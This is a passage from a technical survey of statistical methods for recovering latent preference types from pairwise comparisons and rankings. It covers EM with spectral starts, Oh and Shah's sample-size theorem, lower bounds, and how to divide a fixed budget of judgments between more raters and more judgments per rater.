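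If the analyst instead moves each person entirely to the likelier type and refits, the estimates stay at 0.79 and 0.21 however many times the analyst repeats this, because the majority of each person's answers still decides their group. This hard version maximizes the joint likelihood, which treats every person's type as an unknown to estimate. Lyu and Gu note that these estimates do not converge to the truth when the number of answers per person stays small, a problem that Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott described in 1948. EM maximizes the marginal likelihood, which sums over the types a person might have.

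Soft assignment corrects the estimates of the types, but it adds no information about an individual. In this example, three answers leave a 22% chance of assigning a person to the wrong type even with perfect estimates. This matters more for a recommendation service, which needs to know individual tastes, than for a survey meant to estimate the types and their shares. For crowdsourcing, Jain and Oh first estimate the answer probabilities from moments and then assign items to classes.

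### Why EM needs a good start

Each pass of EM raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but EM can stop at a local maximum. It can also stop at a point that isn't a maximum. If both types in the example start with a win probability of 0.5, everyone gets equal weights and the estimates never move. If they start at 0.51 and 0.49, EM moves away from that point, but at first the gap between the types grows by only about a third per pass. Using many random starts helps but multiplies the computing time.

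A better start can come from the moment methods. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, study this combination for crowdsourcing. Each item has a hidden true label, and several workers, who make different kinds of mistakes, report what they think it is. An item corresponds to a person in a preference study, its true label to the person's type, and each worker to a question. In those terms, their algorithm works as follows:

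1. Divide the questions into three groups and average each person's answers within each group.
2. Compute second and third moments across the groups, then apply whitening and the tensor power method. No entries are missing, because answers from different groups never concern the same question.
3. For each question, average the product of the answer and the same person's average answer in another group. This gives linear equations for the probabilities with which each type gives each answer to that question.
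4. Run EM from these estimates for at least one pass.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a single pass of EM then reaches the best possible rate of convergence, up to a logarithmic factor. The starting estimate can be rough, so a small part of the data is enough to compute it. Unequal eigenvalues in the second-moment table can badly harm the moment estimates, as with the factor of 39 in the earlier example, but they do not affect the final error. Zhang and colleagues also note that moment estimates without EM sometimes perform worse than EM with several random starts.

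The crowdsourcing theorem covers items with enough labels for the algorithm to recover every true label, so it does not apply to people who give three judgments. Crowdsourcing workers also choose among as many labels as there are classes, whereas a comparison has only two outcomes. Averaging comparisons within a group therefore leaves only two numbers, so the procedure can separate at most two types. With more types, the analyst can start EM from the estimates of the tensor method in the previous section.

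Before starting EM, the analyst should keep the estimated shares and win probabilities away from zero, because EM never changes a probability of zero. If a type has zero probability of giving an answer, anyone who gives that answer gets zero weight for that type, so the next M-step returns zero again.

### What one likelihood step adds to spectral clustering

Lyu and Gu group people and then refine the groups once, for cases where everyone answers the same yes-or-no questions. Their method clusters people by the strongest patterns in the table of answers and estimates each group's win probabilities by averaging its members' answers. It then reassigns each person to the group under which their answers are most likely. The clustering and the reassignment both place each person in exactly one group, so the method is meant for long questionnaires.

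Its accuracy depends on how much each question reveals about a person's type. If two types have win probabilities p and p′ on a question, the relevant measure is

I(p, p′) = −2 ln(√(p p′) + √((1 − p)(1 − p′))).

Let I be the total over all questions for the two types that are hardest to tell apart. Lyu and Gu prove that their method misgroups at most about e^(−I/2) of people, and that no method has a better rate in general. When the two types' win probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, each question contributes 0.174, so the error falls by about half for every eight more questions, and somewhat faster at first.

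Spectral clustering alone also has an exponentially small error, but it measures the difference between types by ordinary distance, so it treats a gap between win probabilities of 99% and 90% like a gap between 54.5% and 45.5%. A comparison with the first gap gives six times as much information about a person's type, because almost nobody of one type gives the rarer answer. The likelihood step accounts for this difference in information, so it helps most when many win probabilities are far from 50%.

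Slightly more than 2 ln(m)/δ² questions are enough for spectral clustering to group all m people correctly when the types' choice probabilities differ by δ on every question. With 10,000 people and probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, this is about 115 questions. The result applies to large samples and assumes that no type is rare and that everyone answers every question.

The refinement can also allow for dependent answers. In Lee and Gu's model, answers within a block of questions are correlated, and a similar step uses the estimated correlations to reassign people. With ten types, this step reduced the share of misgrouped people by more than half compared with spectral clustering.

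### A complete procedure for rankings

Nguyen and Zhang apply spectral clustering and then full EM to the Plackett–Luce model. After clustering people by their rankings, they take the log odds of the share of each group that ranks item i above item j. They then fit log scores θ by least squares, matching the differences θ_i − θ_j to these log odds. With data on every pair, item i's log score is its total log odds against the other items, divided by n.

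They prove a guarantee for equally common types that differ on only L of the n items. If L grows at least as fast as some power of n, however small, the error of the starting estimate shrinks roughly like 1/√m. If L grows more slowly, the bound has a second term, for misgrouped people, that does not shrink with more rankings.

EM then refines the scores. Its M-step is the hard part for rankings, and Nguyen and Zhang solve it with a weighted version of an algorithm called Luce spectral ranking. Like Rank Centrality, it finds scores from the long-run behavior of a random walk on the items. For pairwise comparisons, it works as follows:

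1. For each pair, add up the weights a_uk of the people who picked j over i.
2. Move from item i to item j at a rate proportional to this total divided by w_i + w_j, where w are the current scores.
3. Take the share of time the walk spends at each item as its new score, and repeat from step 2 until the scores settle.

When the scores converge, the flow into each item equals the flow out of it. This condition is equivalent to setting the derivative of the weighted log-likelihood to zero, so the result is the exact maximum. The algorithm treats a ranking of n items as n − 1 successive choices, with the top item chosen from all n, the second from the rest, and so on.

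Nguyen and Zhang compared this method, EM-LSR, with three others that also alternate between estimating weights and scores. EMM maximizes the same likelihood with an older and slower algorithm. EM-GMM fits the scores to weighted pairwise frequencies by least squares, and EM-CML treats the comparisons within a ranking as if they were independent. In simulations with 100 items, of which five differed between types, all four were accurate when there were few types. With a moderate number of types, EM-LSR was the most accurate, while EMM did not finish in time. The spectral start was consistently closer to the truth than random starts or starts from the method of moments, so they used it for all four methods.

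The real data include votes from the American Psychological Association (APA) and an Irish constituency, rankings of sushi, and film rankings. Each cell gives the average log-likelihood of a test ranking, where higher is better, and the running time in seconds:

| Dataset | Items | EM-LSR | EM-CML | EM-GMM | EMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APA | 5 | −4.619 (598) | −4.656 (33) | −4.617 (2,200) | −4.614 (9,240) |
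| Sushi | 10 | −13.64 (746) | −14.0 (25) | −13.773 (489) | −13.766 (1,220) |
| Meath, Ireland | 14 | −23.645 (1,480) | −23.885 (497) | −23.69 (29,900) | −23.633 (69,100) |
| Films | 25 | −49.191 (3,710) | −50.095 (2,470) | −49.766 (25,700) | −49.186 (63,000) |
| Films | 100 | −325.873 (11,500) | −329.629 (27,200) | −331.53 (492,000) | timed out |
| Films | 200 | −787.244 (24,500) | −799.036 (81,300) | timed out | timed out |

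For scale, a model that assigns equal probability to every sushi ranking would score −15.10. EM-LSR was 47 times faster than EMM on the Meath ballots and about as accurate. EM-CML was the fastest on small sets of items, but it was always less accurate than EM-LSR and was slower with 100 or more films. Small differences in the table mean little. EM-LSR and EMM should reach the same estimate from the same starting point, yet they differ by 0.126 on sushi, almost as much as EM-LSR and EM-GMM do.

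Soft weights improved the estimates here too. An earlier method by Liu and colleagues (2019) instead assigns each person to one type at random, according to their weights, before fitting the scores. It was only moderately faster than EM-LSR and gave clearly worse estimates. A Bayesian method was slightly more accurate than EM-LSR in simulations, especially with little data, but orders of magnitude slower.

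All these data are full rankings. A sushi ranking contains 45 comparisons, a Meath ballot 91 and a ranking of 200 films 19,900, so each person reveals far more about their type than someone who judges three pairs. The film rankings are also partly artificial, because people rated only some of the films and a matrix-completion algorithm filled in the rest. Nguyen and Zhang suggest replacing the spectral clustering with a method that can compare partial rankings, and they show that their M-step still works for such data. The experiments do not test this extension or studies with a few separate comparisons per person.

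### Choosing by the number of judgments

For two types with win probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the following rule is reasonable:

- With one or two judgments per person, use neither route for unrestricted types. EM will return an answer, but that answer depends on where it starts.
- With three to about ten, start from moments and refine with EM. Grouping can supply an additional start, but not the final estimates.
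- With about ten to twenty, group people first and then run EM with soft weights.
- With more than twenty, grouping alone gives nearly correct win rates if the types are real. A few passes of EM are still cheap.

These limits depend on how distinct the types are. With win probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, three judgments per person leave 3% of people misgrouped, while 0.6 and 0.4 require about 90 judgments for the same accuracy. An analyst with rough estimates from a pilot study can add up I over the questions each person will answer. A total of 3 to 4 means about 3% of people are misgrouped, a total of 2 about 8%, and a total of 0.5 about 22%. With more than two types, the total for the two most similar types is the one that matters, so one similar pair can require moment-based methods even when the others are easy to separate.

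## How many people are needed: guarantees and lower bounds

A study can be far too small to recover a population's types even when the population is identifiable. The number of judgments per person (ℓ), the number of people (m) and the total number of judgments (mℓ) all matter when planning a study. Each has its own lower limit, and more of one does not always make up for too little of another.

### Oh and Shah's theorem

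*Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* contains a guarantee for its tensor method, without the constant entry described earlier. The theorem has three conditions on the types and the N pairs in use:

- Rank: the second-moment table M2 has rank r. Its largest singular value is σ_1 and its smallest nonzero one is σ_r.
- Incoherence: N is at least C r^3.5 μ^6 (σ_1/σ_r)^4.5, where C is an unspecified constant. The number μ measures how much the patterns in M2 concentrate on a few pairs. It is 1 if they spread evenly and √(N/r) if one of them involves a single pair.
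- Graph: the pairs in use connect all the items. The guarantee improves with the spectral gap ξ, which is large if a random walk along the pairs quickly forgets where it started.

With high probability, the method then estimates every type's share to within ε if the number of people is at least

C · [r N⁴ log N / (q_min σ_1² ε²)] · [1/ℓ² + σ_1/(ℓN) + r⁴σ_1⁴/σ_r⁵],

where q_min is the share of the smallest type. The relative error in each type's item scores is at most

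C √(r q_max σ_1 b⁵ d_max² / (q_min ξ² d_min²)) · ε.

Here q_max is the share of the largest type, b is the largest ratio between two scores within a type, and d_max and d_min are the largest and smallest numbers of pairs that contain the same item. Because of the factor b⁵, if a type's best item scores ten times as high as its worst, the bound on the error is 316 times what it would be for equal scores.

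The incoherence condition can also require a very large number of pairs. For the earlier example of two equally common types with scores between 1 and 2, Oh and Shah prove that μ is at most 15. With μ = 15, the condition requires about 270 million pairs, even if C is 1. The actual μ is at most about 2.4 when there are many items, which reduces the requirement to about 2,300 pairs, or all the pairs among 68 items.

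### Where the factors come from

For well-separated types, Oh and Shah summarize the theorem as requiring on the order of r^3.5 n³ (log n)⁴ people. Types count as well separated if their shares are similar and their lists of average answers point in different directions, with a cosine below 1/(2r) for any two types. (The condition should refer to the cosine's absolute value. Two exactly opposite types have a cosine of −1, and their M2 fails the rank condition.)

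The factor N³ contributes n³(log n)³, because about n log n random pairs are enough to connect the items well. The remaining log n comes from bounding the errors in the whole table at once. Two of the three powers of N come from N⁴/σ_1², which is of order N² because σ_1 is proportional to N. The third arises because accurate scores require ε² to be of order 1/(rN).

In the r^3.5 bound on N, one factor of r appears in the formula itself, another comes from q_min = 1/r, and a third from ε². The remaining √r comes from the last term in the brackets, which is about r⁴/N, or √r at the minimum N of r^3.5.

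This calculation treats σ_1 and σ_r as fixed fractions of N for any number of types. But the singular values of M2 add up to at most N, so the smallest, σ_r, is at most N/r. With this bound, the formula gives r⁴ instead of r^3.5 when N is at least r⁵, and up to r^5.5 when N is smaller.

The dependence on n, however, is better than the summary suggests. For a fixed number of well-separated types, an inequality in the proof requires only about N² log N/ℓ people, or n²(log n)³ when ℓ is fixed. Oh and Shah then simplify it by using the incoherence condition to replace (σ_1/σ_r)⁴ with N. If the singular values are similar, that ratio is close to 1, so the simplification multiplies the required number of people by about N, which is 460 in an example with 100 items and 460 pairs.

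The number of people needed should grow as N², because one person answers both of two given pairs with probability of about ℓ²/N². A study therefore needs about N²/ℓ² people before a typical entry of M2 has even one observation.

The summary formula does not indicate how many people an actual study needs. For three types and 100 items, it gives 21 billion people, leaving out the constant. The theorem is useful because it shows that the required number of people grows polynomially with the numbers of items and types when the types are well separated.

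### When types are close together

The theorem is sensitive to similar types because of the term r⁴σ_1⁴/σ_r⁵. If σ_r halves while σ_1 stays the same, this term becomes 32 times as large, and the incoherence condition requires 23 times as many pairs.

Part of this growth comes from whitening, which magnifies noise in proportion to σ_r^(−3/2), as in the earlier example with the factor of 39. The number of people needed to offset this is proportional to σ_r^(−3). The proof has higher powers of 1/σ_r because it allows the estimated patterns to be up to 6σ_1/σ_r times more concentrated on a few pairs than the true ones.

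For two equally common types, M2 is the sum of a pattern for their average and a pattern for their difference. The strength of the second pattern is proportional to the square of the distance between the types. Halving the distance therefore reduces σ_r to about a quarter, which by the whitening calculation multiplies the number of people needed by 4³ = 64.

An exact calculation agrees. Suppose everyone answers the same three questions, and the types' win probabilities differ by g on each of them, symmetrically around 50%. The analyst knows none of this and estimates the shares from the formula in Hall and Zhou's work,

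(q_2 − q_1)/√(q_1 q_2) = D/√(C_12 C_13 C_23),

where the Cs are covariances and D is the average product of the three answers' deviations from their means. Coding answers as 0 or 1, each deviation is ±1/2, so the product is ±1/8, and the standard error of D is about 1/(8√m). The denominator is g³/8. The ratio therefore has a standard error of about 1/(g³√m), and that of the estimated share is a quarter as large. A standard error of five percentage points then takes about 25/g⁶ people. The exact figures, which also allow for the error in the estimated means, are:

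| Win probabilities | Gap g | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.8 | 130 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.4 | 5,800 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.2 | 390,000 |

Halving the gap from 0.4 to 0.2 multiplies the number of people needed by 67. If the analyst knew everyone's type, 100 people would be enough in every row.

The sixth power arises generally when two types nearly coincide. Heinrich and Kahn's *Minimax rates for finite mixture estimation* (2015) shows that when an analyst allows for r types but the truth is close to a population with only r_0, the error in the estimated mixture generally cannot shrink faster than m^(−1/(4(r − r_0) + 2)) as the number of people, m, grows. For two types that nearly merge into one, this rate is m^(−1/6), so halving the error takes 64 times as many people. For three types that nearly merge into one, it takes 1,024 times as many.

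More judgments per person weaken this effect. When people give enough judgments to reveal their own type, shrinking the gap from 0.4 to 0.2 cuts the information per question from 0.174 to 0.041, so keeping the share of misgrouped people roughly the same takes about four times as many judgments per person.

### Has later work improved the bound?

Wu and colleagues argue that grouping people needs far fewer judgments than Oh and Shah's method. They put the tensor method at r^1.5 n³ judgments per type, times powers of log n, and their own at rn, times similar factors. (Dividing Oh and Shah's published total by r gives r^2.5 instead of r^1.5.)

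Grouping people still takes about r² judgments from each person, times logarithmic factors, so the improvement does not extend to studies with only three judgments per person.

No later theorem appears to have replaced Oh and Shah's for the case where each person compares a few random pairs. Tang noted in 2020 that almost all approaches to learning mixtures of logits were empirical, with few provable results. In September 2026, Fang and colleagues left mixtures out of their review of estimation theory because the methods were still "mostly empirical".

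### Limits on judgments per person

Some different populations produce identical data when each person gives too few judgments, so we cannot tell them apart by recruiting more people. Ammar and his coauthors proved that this can happen with up to n/2 types among n items, even if each person ranks about log n items.

We can build such populations by extending the four-item example at the start to 2k items, arranged in k couples. Everyone ranks the couples in the same order, and types differ only in which member of each couple they put first. The types in population 1 reverse an even number of couples, and those in population 2 reverse an odd number. Each population contains all 2^(k−1) such types in equal shares.

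If we leave out any item, we no longer see the order within its couple, and the other couples show every combination of reversals equally often in both populations. So we cannot tell the populations apart if each person ranks only 2k − 1 items or makes only k − 1 comparisons. With 64 items and 32 types, the populations differ on six couples. If each person ranks 11 of these 12 items, or makes five comparisons, we learn nothing about which population they belong to. Six comparisons by the same person, one for each couple, would be enough to tell.

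This does not contradict generic identifiability, because these populations are exceptions to it. The rank condition excludes many of them. For example, eight types of this kind differ on four couples, so their M2 has rank at most 5.

#### A distribution of individual probabilities

A related limit applies when people do not fall into a known number of types. Suppose each person has their own probability p of picking the first-named item and answers the question ℓ times. As before, the data determine only the first ℓ moments of p.

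In the earlier example with four answers per person, the win probabilities of the two look-alike populations alternate along six evenly spaced values. The same construction works for any number of answers ℓ, with ℓ + 2 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. Turning one population into the other requires changing each person's probability by 1/(ℓ + 1) on average, which is called the transport distance. With four answers per person, this distance is 0.2, so any estimate is off by at least 0.1 for one of the two populations.

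Kevin Tian, Weihao Kong and Gregory Valiant showed in 2017 that if each person gives ℓ judgments, errors of order 1/ℓ are achievable with enough people. The obvious estimate, which takes each person's observed win rate as their probability, does worse. If everyone is indifferent and gives ten judgments, the observed win rates still vary, and their distribution is a transport distance of 0.12 from the truth, however many people there are.

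Korlakai Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, proved that maximum likelihood achieves the best possible rate. With m people and ℓ judgments per person, once ℓ exceeds a multiple of log m, and over a very wide range beyond that, the error is of order 1/√(ℓ log m), compared with 1/√ℓ for the obvious estimate. More people therefore reduce the error, but extremely slowly. Halving it by recruitment alone requires log m to quadruple, which means going from 10,000 people to 10^16. Collecting four times as many judgments per person would have the same effect.

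Lee and Kennedy (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Learning Smooth Populations of Parameters*, find a similar pattern when the probabilities follow a smooth curve and the aim is to estimate its height at a given point. When the number of judgments per person, ℓ, is small, part of the error remains no matter how many people are sampled. When ℓ is intermediate, adding people reduces the sampling error, but ℓ limits how much detail the analyst can see. When ℓ is large, the accuracy is the same as if the analyst observed each person's probability directly. Lee and Kennedy also extend the result to people who give different numbers of judgments.

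#### Ranking items by average utility

Even a single ranking for the whole population can require several judgments per person. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study how to rank language models by their average utility across users and tasks. A user whose utility for one model is L higher than for another prefers the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βL)), where β is a known constant.

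One comparison per user shows only the average of these probabilities, which can favor the wrong model. Suppose β is 5, 30% of users gain 1 from choosing model A over model B, and the other 70% lose 0.35. Model A's average utility is 0.055 higher, but it wins only 40% of the comparisons because the probability of choosing a model barely rises once the preference for it is strong.

Aiyer and Shao's solution is to ask the same user to repeat the comparison on the same task d times. If A wins W of them, they estimate βL by H_W − H_(d−W), where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. With p the probability that A wins, the average of this estimate is

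Σ_{k=1}^{d} (p^k − (1 − p)^k)/k,

which is the series for βL cut off after d terms. Each additional repetition adds a term, so the bias shrinks exponentially. With β = 1 and ten repetitions, it is at most about 0.01.

The number of repetitions has to grow like log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap between two models' average utilities, and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can work with slower growth. A more obvious approach, which limits each user's estimated utility difference to the possible range and then averages, can require on the order of 1/Δ² repetitions because limiting the estimates biases the average. The number of users and tasks must also be of order 1/Δ² for each model, times a logarithm. One of Aiyer and Shao's methods stops at a random point and uses only a constant number of repetitions on average, although a few users still have to give many. These results assume that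 a user's repeated answers are independent, so the earlier caution about memory applies.

### How the number of people grows with the number of types

With enough judgments per person to identify the types, the required number of people can still grow exponentially with the number of types. Take the two look-alike populations from the previous subsection, each with r types, and ask everyone the question 2r − 1 times, the smallest number that distinguishes them. The table shows roughly how many people an analyst needs to tell which population they come from with a 5% chance of error:

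| Types | Judgments per person | People | Total judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 44 | 130 |
| 3 | 5 | 1,500 | 7,700 |
| 4 | 7 | 61,000 | 430,000 |
| 5 | 9 | 2.6 million | 24 million |

Each additional type multiplies the number of people needed by about 40, even though the types are not especially similar (with five types, their win probabilities are 22 percentage points apart). So many people are needed because the two populations being compared have the same first 2r − 2 moments, where r is the number of types, and differ only slightly in the next one. This is also an easier task than usual, since the analyst only has to choose between two candidate populations.

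Rabani, Schulman and Swamy proved this kind of lower bound in *Learning Mixtures of Arbitrary Distributions over Large Discrete Domains* (2012). They showed that reconstructing some populations of r types, separated by a constant multiple of 1/r, takes a number of people exponential in r. This holds even if each person gives several times the minimum number of judgments, as long as the number per person, ℓ, stays proportional to r.

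Gordon and colleagues extend the bound to other separations. If ζ is the smallest difference between any two types' win probabilities on any question, some populations require at least (1/(rζ))^(cr) people, where c is a constant. Their tensor algorithm nearly matches this bound, except when ζ is close to its maximum of about 1/r. The number of people it needs also grows with a power of 1/q_min and with 1/ε², where ε is the desired accuracy. *Causal Discovery in Mixtures of Populations* (2023) describes this algorithm as the best known for the problem.

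Gordon and colleagues aim to recover the types themselves. Some earlier work had the easier goal of finding any mixture that predicts the answers well, even if its types are wrong. For L questions, an algorithm by Sitan Chen and Ankur Moitra reaches this easier goal with a number of people that grows like r^(c r³) L^(c r²), for some constant c. They also showed that the number grows only like L^(c log r) when each type is either certain or completely indifferent on each question, because the win probabilities can then take just three values.

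These exponential lower bounds are compatible with Oh and Shah's polynomial guarantee because the populations used to prove them violate its conditions. If everyone answers the same question repeatedly, the types lie on a line, so σ_r is zero for three or more types even with the constant entry. When different questions separate the types in different directions, as Oh and Shah assume, the number of people needed grows much more slowly. A researcher can reduce the required sample by choosing varied questions, as long as the types disagree in different ways.

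### Total judgments and individual scores

Even if the analyst knows everyone's type, there is a minimum total number of judgments. Wu and colleagues cite proofs that any method needs on the order of n judgments to estimate the scores of n items for a single type, and that maximum likelihood needs about n log n. Judgments from other types do not help, so r equally common types require at least on the order of rn judgments in total, or rn/ℓ people giving ℓ judgments each. For three types, 100 items and three judgments per person, that is about 100 people, times a constant. This is so far below the 21 billion from Oh and Shah's summary that theory barely constrains the true requirement.

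Learning every individual's preferences is a different goal and requires more comparisons per person. In *Preference Completion*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015) give each person their own list of log scores and assume that the people-by-items table of these scores has rank r. Each person's scores are therefore a weighted combination of r shared lists, with weights that can differ between people. A population of r types is a special case in which each person puts all their weight on one list.

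A table of rank r with m people and n items has about r(m + n) free numbers. Dividing by the number of people gives

r(1 + n/m)

numbers per person. Park and colleagues prove that, up to logarithms, this many comparisons per person are both necessary and sufficient to predict people's choices. With a rank of 5, 1,000 people and 10,000 items, the formula gives 55 comparisons per person. With 100,000 people it gives 5.5, and with more people it approaches 5 but never falls below it.

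Their method fits the table by minimizing the prediction loss on the observed comparisons, while limiting the sum of the table's singular values as a stand-in for its rank. The guarantee assumes that no person–item combination appears much more often than the others. The sufficient number of comparisons includes a factor of log²(m + n), which is about 135 for 100,000 people and 10,000 items. Ignoring the constant, that number is about 740 per person, compared with about 92,000 for estimating each person's scores separately. With 10,000 people and 100 items, the logarithmic factor removes nearly all of the advantage, and the numbers are about 430 and 460 per person.

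The lower bound also shows how much extra people can help. For some tables, the average prediction loss exceeds the best possible by at least a constant times √(r(1 + n/m)/ℓ). More people help estimate the r shared lists, which reduces the n/m term. Once there are many more people than items, n/m is nearly zero, but the bound stays near a constant times √(r/ℓ) because each person has r unknown weights that only their own judgments can reveal.

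## Splitting a fixed budget between more raters and more judgments per rater

With a fixed budget of judgments, asking each person for more of them means recruiting fewer people. The best split depends on what the study is meant to measure. Estimating a population average requires many people. Estimating the preferences of latent types requires several judgments from each person, and estimating the share of people in each type requires both.

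### An average preference

Suppose a study measures how often people pick the longer of two responses, using random pairs. Person u does so with probability p_u. Let B be the variance of p_u between people, and let W be the average of p_u(1 − p_u), which is the variance of one answer around that person's own probability. If each person gives ℓ independent answers, their observed rates have variance B + W/ℓ. Averaging over m people gives

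variance of the average = B/m + W/(mℓ).

The first term depends only on the number of people, and the second only on the total number of judgments, mℓ. With a fixed total, one judgment per person is therefore best.

Recruiting a person also costs something, for instance for screening and instructions. Let that cost be c_0, and let each judgment cost c_1. A budget C then pays for C/(c_0 + c_1ℓ) people, and the variance is

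(B + W/ℓ)(c_0 + c_1ℓ)/C.

Multiplying out gives two terms that depend on ℓ, Bc_1ℓ and Wc_0/ℓ. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

ℓ = √(c_0 W/(c_1 B)).

For example, if 60% of people pick the longer response with probability 0.8 and the rest with probability 0.2, then B = 0.0864 and W = 0.16. If recruiting someone costs as much as five judgments, the best ℓ is about three. Compared with three judgments per person, one would raise the variance by 32%, ten would raise it by 37%, and thirty would nearly triple it. If recruiting costs as much as 20 judgments, the best ℓ is about six. The formula for the best ℓ does not include the total budget, so a larger budget should pay for more people, with the same number of judgments each.

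The formula also implies that, for a fixed total number of judgments, collecting ℓ from each person instead of one multiplies the variance by 1 + (ℓ − 1)ρ, where ρ = B/(B + W). In the example, ρ is 0.35, so 12,000 judgments from 1,200 people give about the same precision as one judgment from each of 2,900 people.

The split matters less if the study only needs a separate average answer for each pair. If nobody answers the same pair twice, the precision of each average depends only on how many answers that pair receives. The between-person term matters again when the analyst combines pairs, for example to estimate an item's overall win rate.

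Some summaries of a population's preferences, such as Nash welfare, require more than an average. Nash welfare is the average logarithm of utility, so it penalizes responses that some people value very little. For linear utilities, Ge and colleagues show how to approximate it from the first k moments of taste, which k comparisons per person provide. If utilities are positive and the largest is at most four times the smallest, the approximation error is at most 0.17 with one moment, 0.037 with two and 0.009 with three.

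### Four ways to spend 12,000 judgments

For latent types, one or two judgments per person leave the third moments unobserved. Suppose that 60% of people belong to a type that picks the longer response with probability 0.7, and 40% to a type that picks it with probability 0.3. The analyst knows that there are two types but not these numbers. The table gives the standard errors of the maximum likelihood estimates in large samples, calculated from the model:

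| People × judgments | Triples of answers by one person | Share, if everyone's type were known | Share, types unknown | Win probability of 0.7 | Win probability of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 × 1 | 0 | 0.0045 | not identifiable | not identifiable | not identifiable |
| 4,000 × 3 | 4,000 | 0.0077 | 0.060 | 0.021 | 0.030 |
| 1,200 × 10 | 144,000 | 0.0141 | 0.021 | 0.0078 | 0.0103 |
| 400 × 30 | 1,624,000 | 0.0245 | 0.025 | 0.0057 | 0.0071 |

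With three judgments each, 4,000 people would give the share to within about 0.8 percentage points if their types were known. The actual error is almost eight times larger, because three answers are weak evidence of a person's type. With 30 judgments each, nearly everyone's type is clear, so most of the error comes from having only 400 people. Of these four designs, ten judgments per person gives the most accurate share.

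The estimates of the win probabilities keep getting more precise with more judgments per person. If everyone's type were known, the standard errors of these estimates would be 0.0054 and 0.0066 however the study divided the 12,000 judgments, and the design with 30 judgments per person comes close to those values.

Collecting more judgments per person helps less than the number of triples suggests, because one person's triples reuse the same answers and share a single type. On a fixed budget, going from 10 to 30 judgments per person produces 11 times as many triples, but it reduces the error in the first win probability by only about a quarter and makes the estimated share less accurate.

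Triples matter more when types have different preferences on each pair. The 45 pairs among ten items form 14,190 possible triples of pairs. With three judgments per person, each triple occurs 0.28 times on average, so most never occur. With ten judgments per person, the average is ten.

More judgments per person are needed when the types are similar. If the win probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, each answer would give about a quarter as much information about a person's type. It would then take about 42 judgments to match the information from ten, so the budget would cover fewer than 300 people and the standard error of the estimated share would be about four percentage points. More people are needed when a type is rare, because a sample of 400 contains only about 20 members of a type with a 5% share.

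### What the theoretical bound says about the split

Oh and Shah's theorem gives a sufficient number of people for any ℓ, so it might seem to show which split is best. Multiplying that number by ℓ gives the total number of judgments,

C · [r N⁴ log N / (q_min σ_1² ε²)] · [1/ℓ + σ_1/N + r⁴σ_1⁴ℓ/σ_r⁵].

In *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data*, the example with two equally common types has σ_1 at most 0.02N and σ_2 at least 0.017N. At these values, the last bracket is

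1/ℓ + 0.02 + 1,800ℓ/N.

Since ℓ is at most N, the bracket stays between two constants however many judgments each person gives. The first factor is proportional to N² log N/ε², so the bound on total judgments has the same order for small and large ℓ. The penalty the paper describes for collecting few judgments per person is that more people are needed. For a fixed accuracy in the scores, the bound requires about N³ log N people if each gives a constant number of judgments and about N² log N people if each gives a number proportional to N. The total is about N³ log N judgments either way.

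Two totals of the same order can still differ by a large constant factor. For 100 items and all 4,950 pairs, the bracketed expression is 1.4 with three judgments per person and 11 with thirty. For a million pairs, it is 0.36 with three and 0.11 with thirty, so thirty judgments give the smaller value instead.

But neither comparison is a reason to choose a design. An upper bound is a number of judgments that the proof shows to be enough, and the proof may be looser for some values of ℓ than for others. Here, its bound on the error in the third moments does not shrink as ℓ grows, because it uses only the largest contribution one person could make and ignores the benefit of averaging over that person's many triples. The formula also gives a finite number for one or two judgments per person, although the algorithm would then divide by zero when it scales the third moments. Only matching upper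 and lower bounds for each ℓ, or a direct calculation like the one in the table, can show which split is better.

### Simulations and field studies

Wurpts and Geiser (2014), in *Is adding more indicators to a latent class analysis beneficial or detrimental?*, simulated populations with two or three types, using samples of 70 to 2,000 people who each answered 4 to 12 yes-or-no questions. More questions partly made up for fewer people. With at least 300 people and six questions, the average relative error in the estimated share of people in each type was generally below 10% if the answer probabilities were 0.8 and 0.2 or more extreme. They dropped all conditions with 70 people because, in nearly all of them, the fit often failed to converge or gave types too unclear to match with the true ones. Actual studies are likely to do worse because the simulations started each fit from the true parameters.

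They advise against using fewer than five questions, because simulations with four or five did badly. They suspected that this was partly due to the types they had simulated, and the identifiability results support this for two types. The two types had the same answer probabilities on questions 1, 2 and 5, so they differed on only two of the first four or five questions. Identifying two types requires three questions on which they differ, so adding more people could not have identified them without further information. A covariate that predicts a person's type can serve as the third measurement, and strong covariates helped most when there were few questions.

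*A systematic review of latent class analysis in psychology* recommends using more than five questions where possible, citing this study among others, but says fewer are enough if the questions separate the types well. When planning a study of types, it is safer to count only the questions on which the types are likely to differ.

Unlike these simulations, *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) held the total number of judgments fixed, dividing a given number of pairwise comparisons among more or fewer judges. When the total was small, adding judges could make the estimated ranking worse, because each judge contributed too few comparisons for a reliable summary. When the total was large, adding judges consistently improved the ranking's correlation with a reference ranking. The paper suggests choosing the number of judges in proportion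 to the total number of comparisons, which keeps the number per judge constant, as in the formula for averages.

Ignoring who gave which answer can make a study seem to need fewer ratings than it does. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled a dataset in which the same raters judged batches of 20 comments for toxicity. They simulated one model that matched the human ratings and another with 30% of its answers randomly altered, then measured how many ratings it took to detect the difference. When they sampled raters separately for each comment, it took 500 ratings on seven of the eight measures and 1,000 on precision. Keeping the batches together raised the requirement to 2,500 on five of the eight, including accuracy.

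For an average, the factor 1 + (ℓ − 1)ρ would be about five if each person gave ℓ = 20 ratings and ρ were 0.21, so a fivefold increase is plausible. The exact ratio is uncertain because only a few budgets were tried, such as 500, 1,000 and 2,500.

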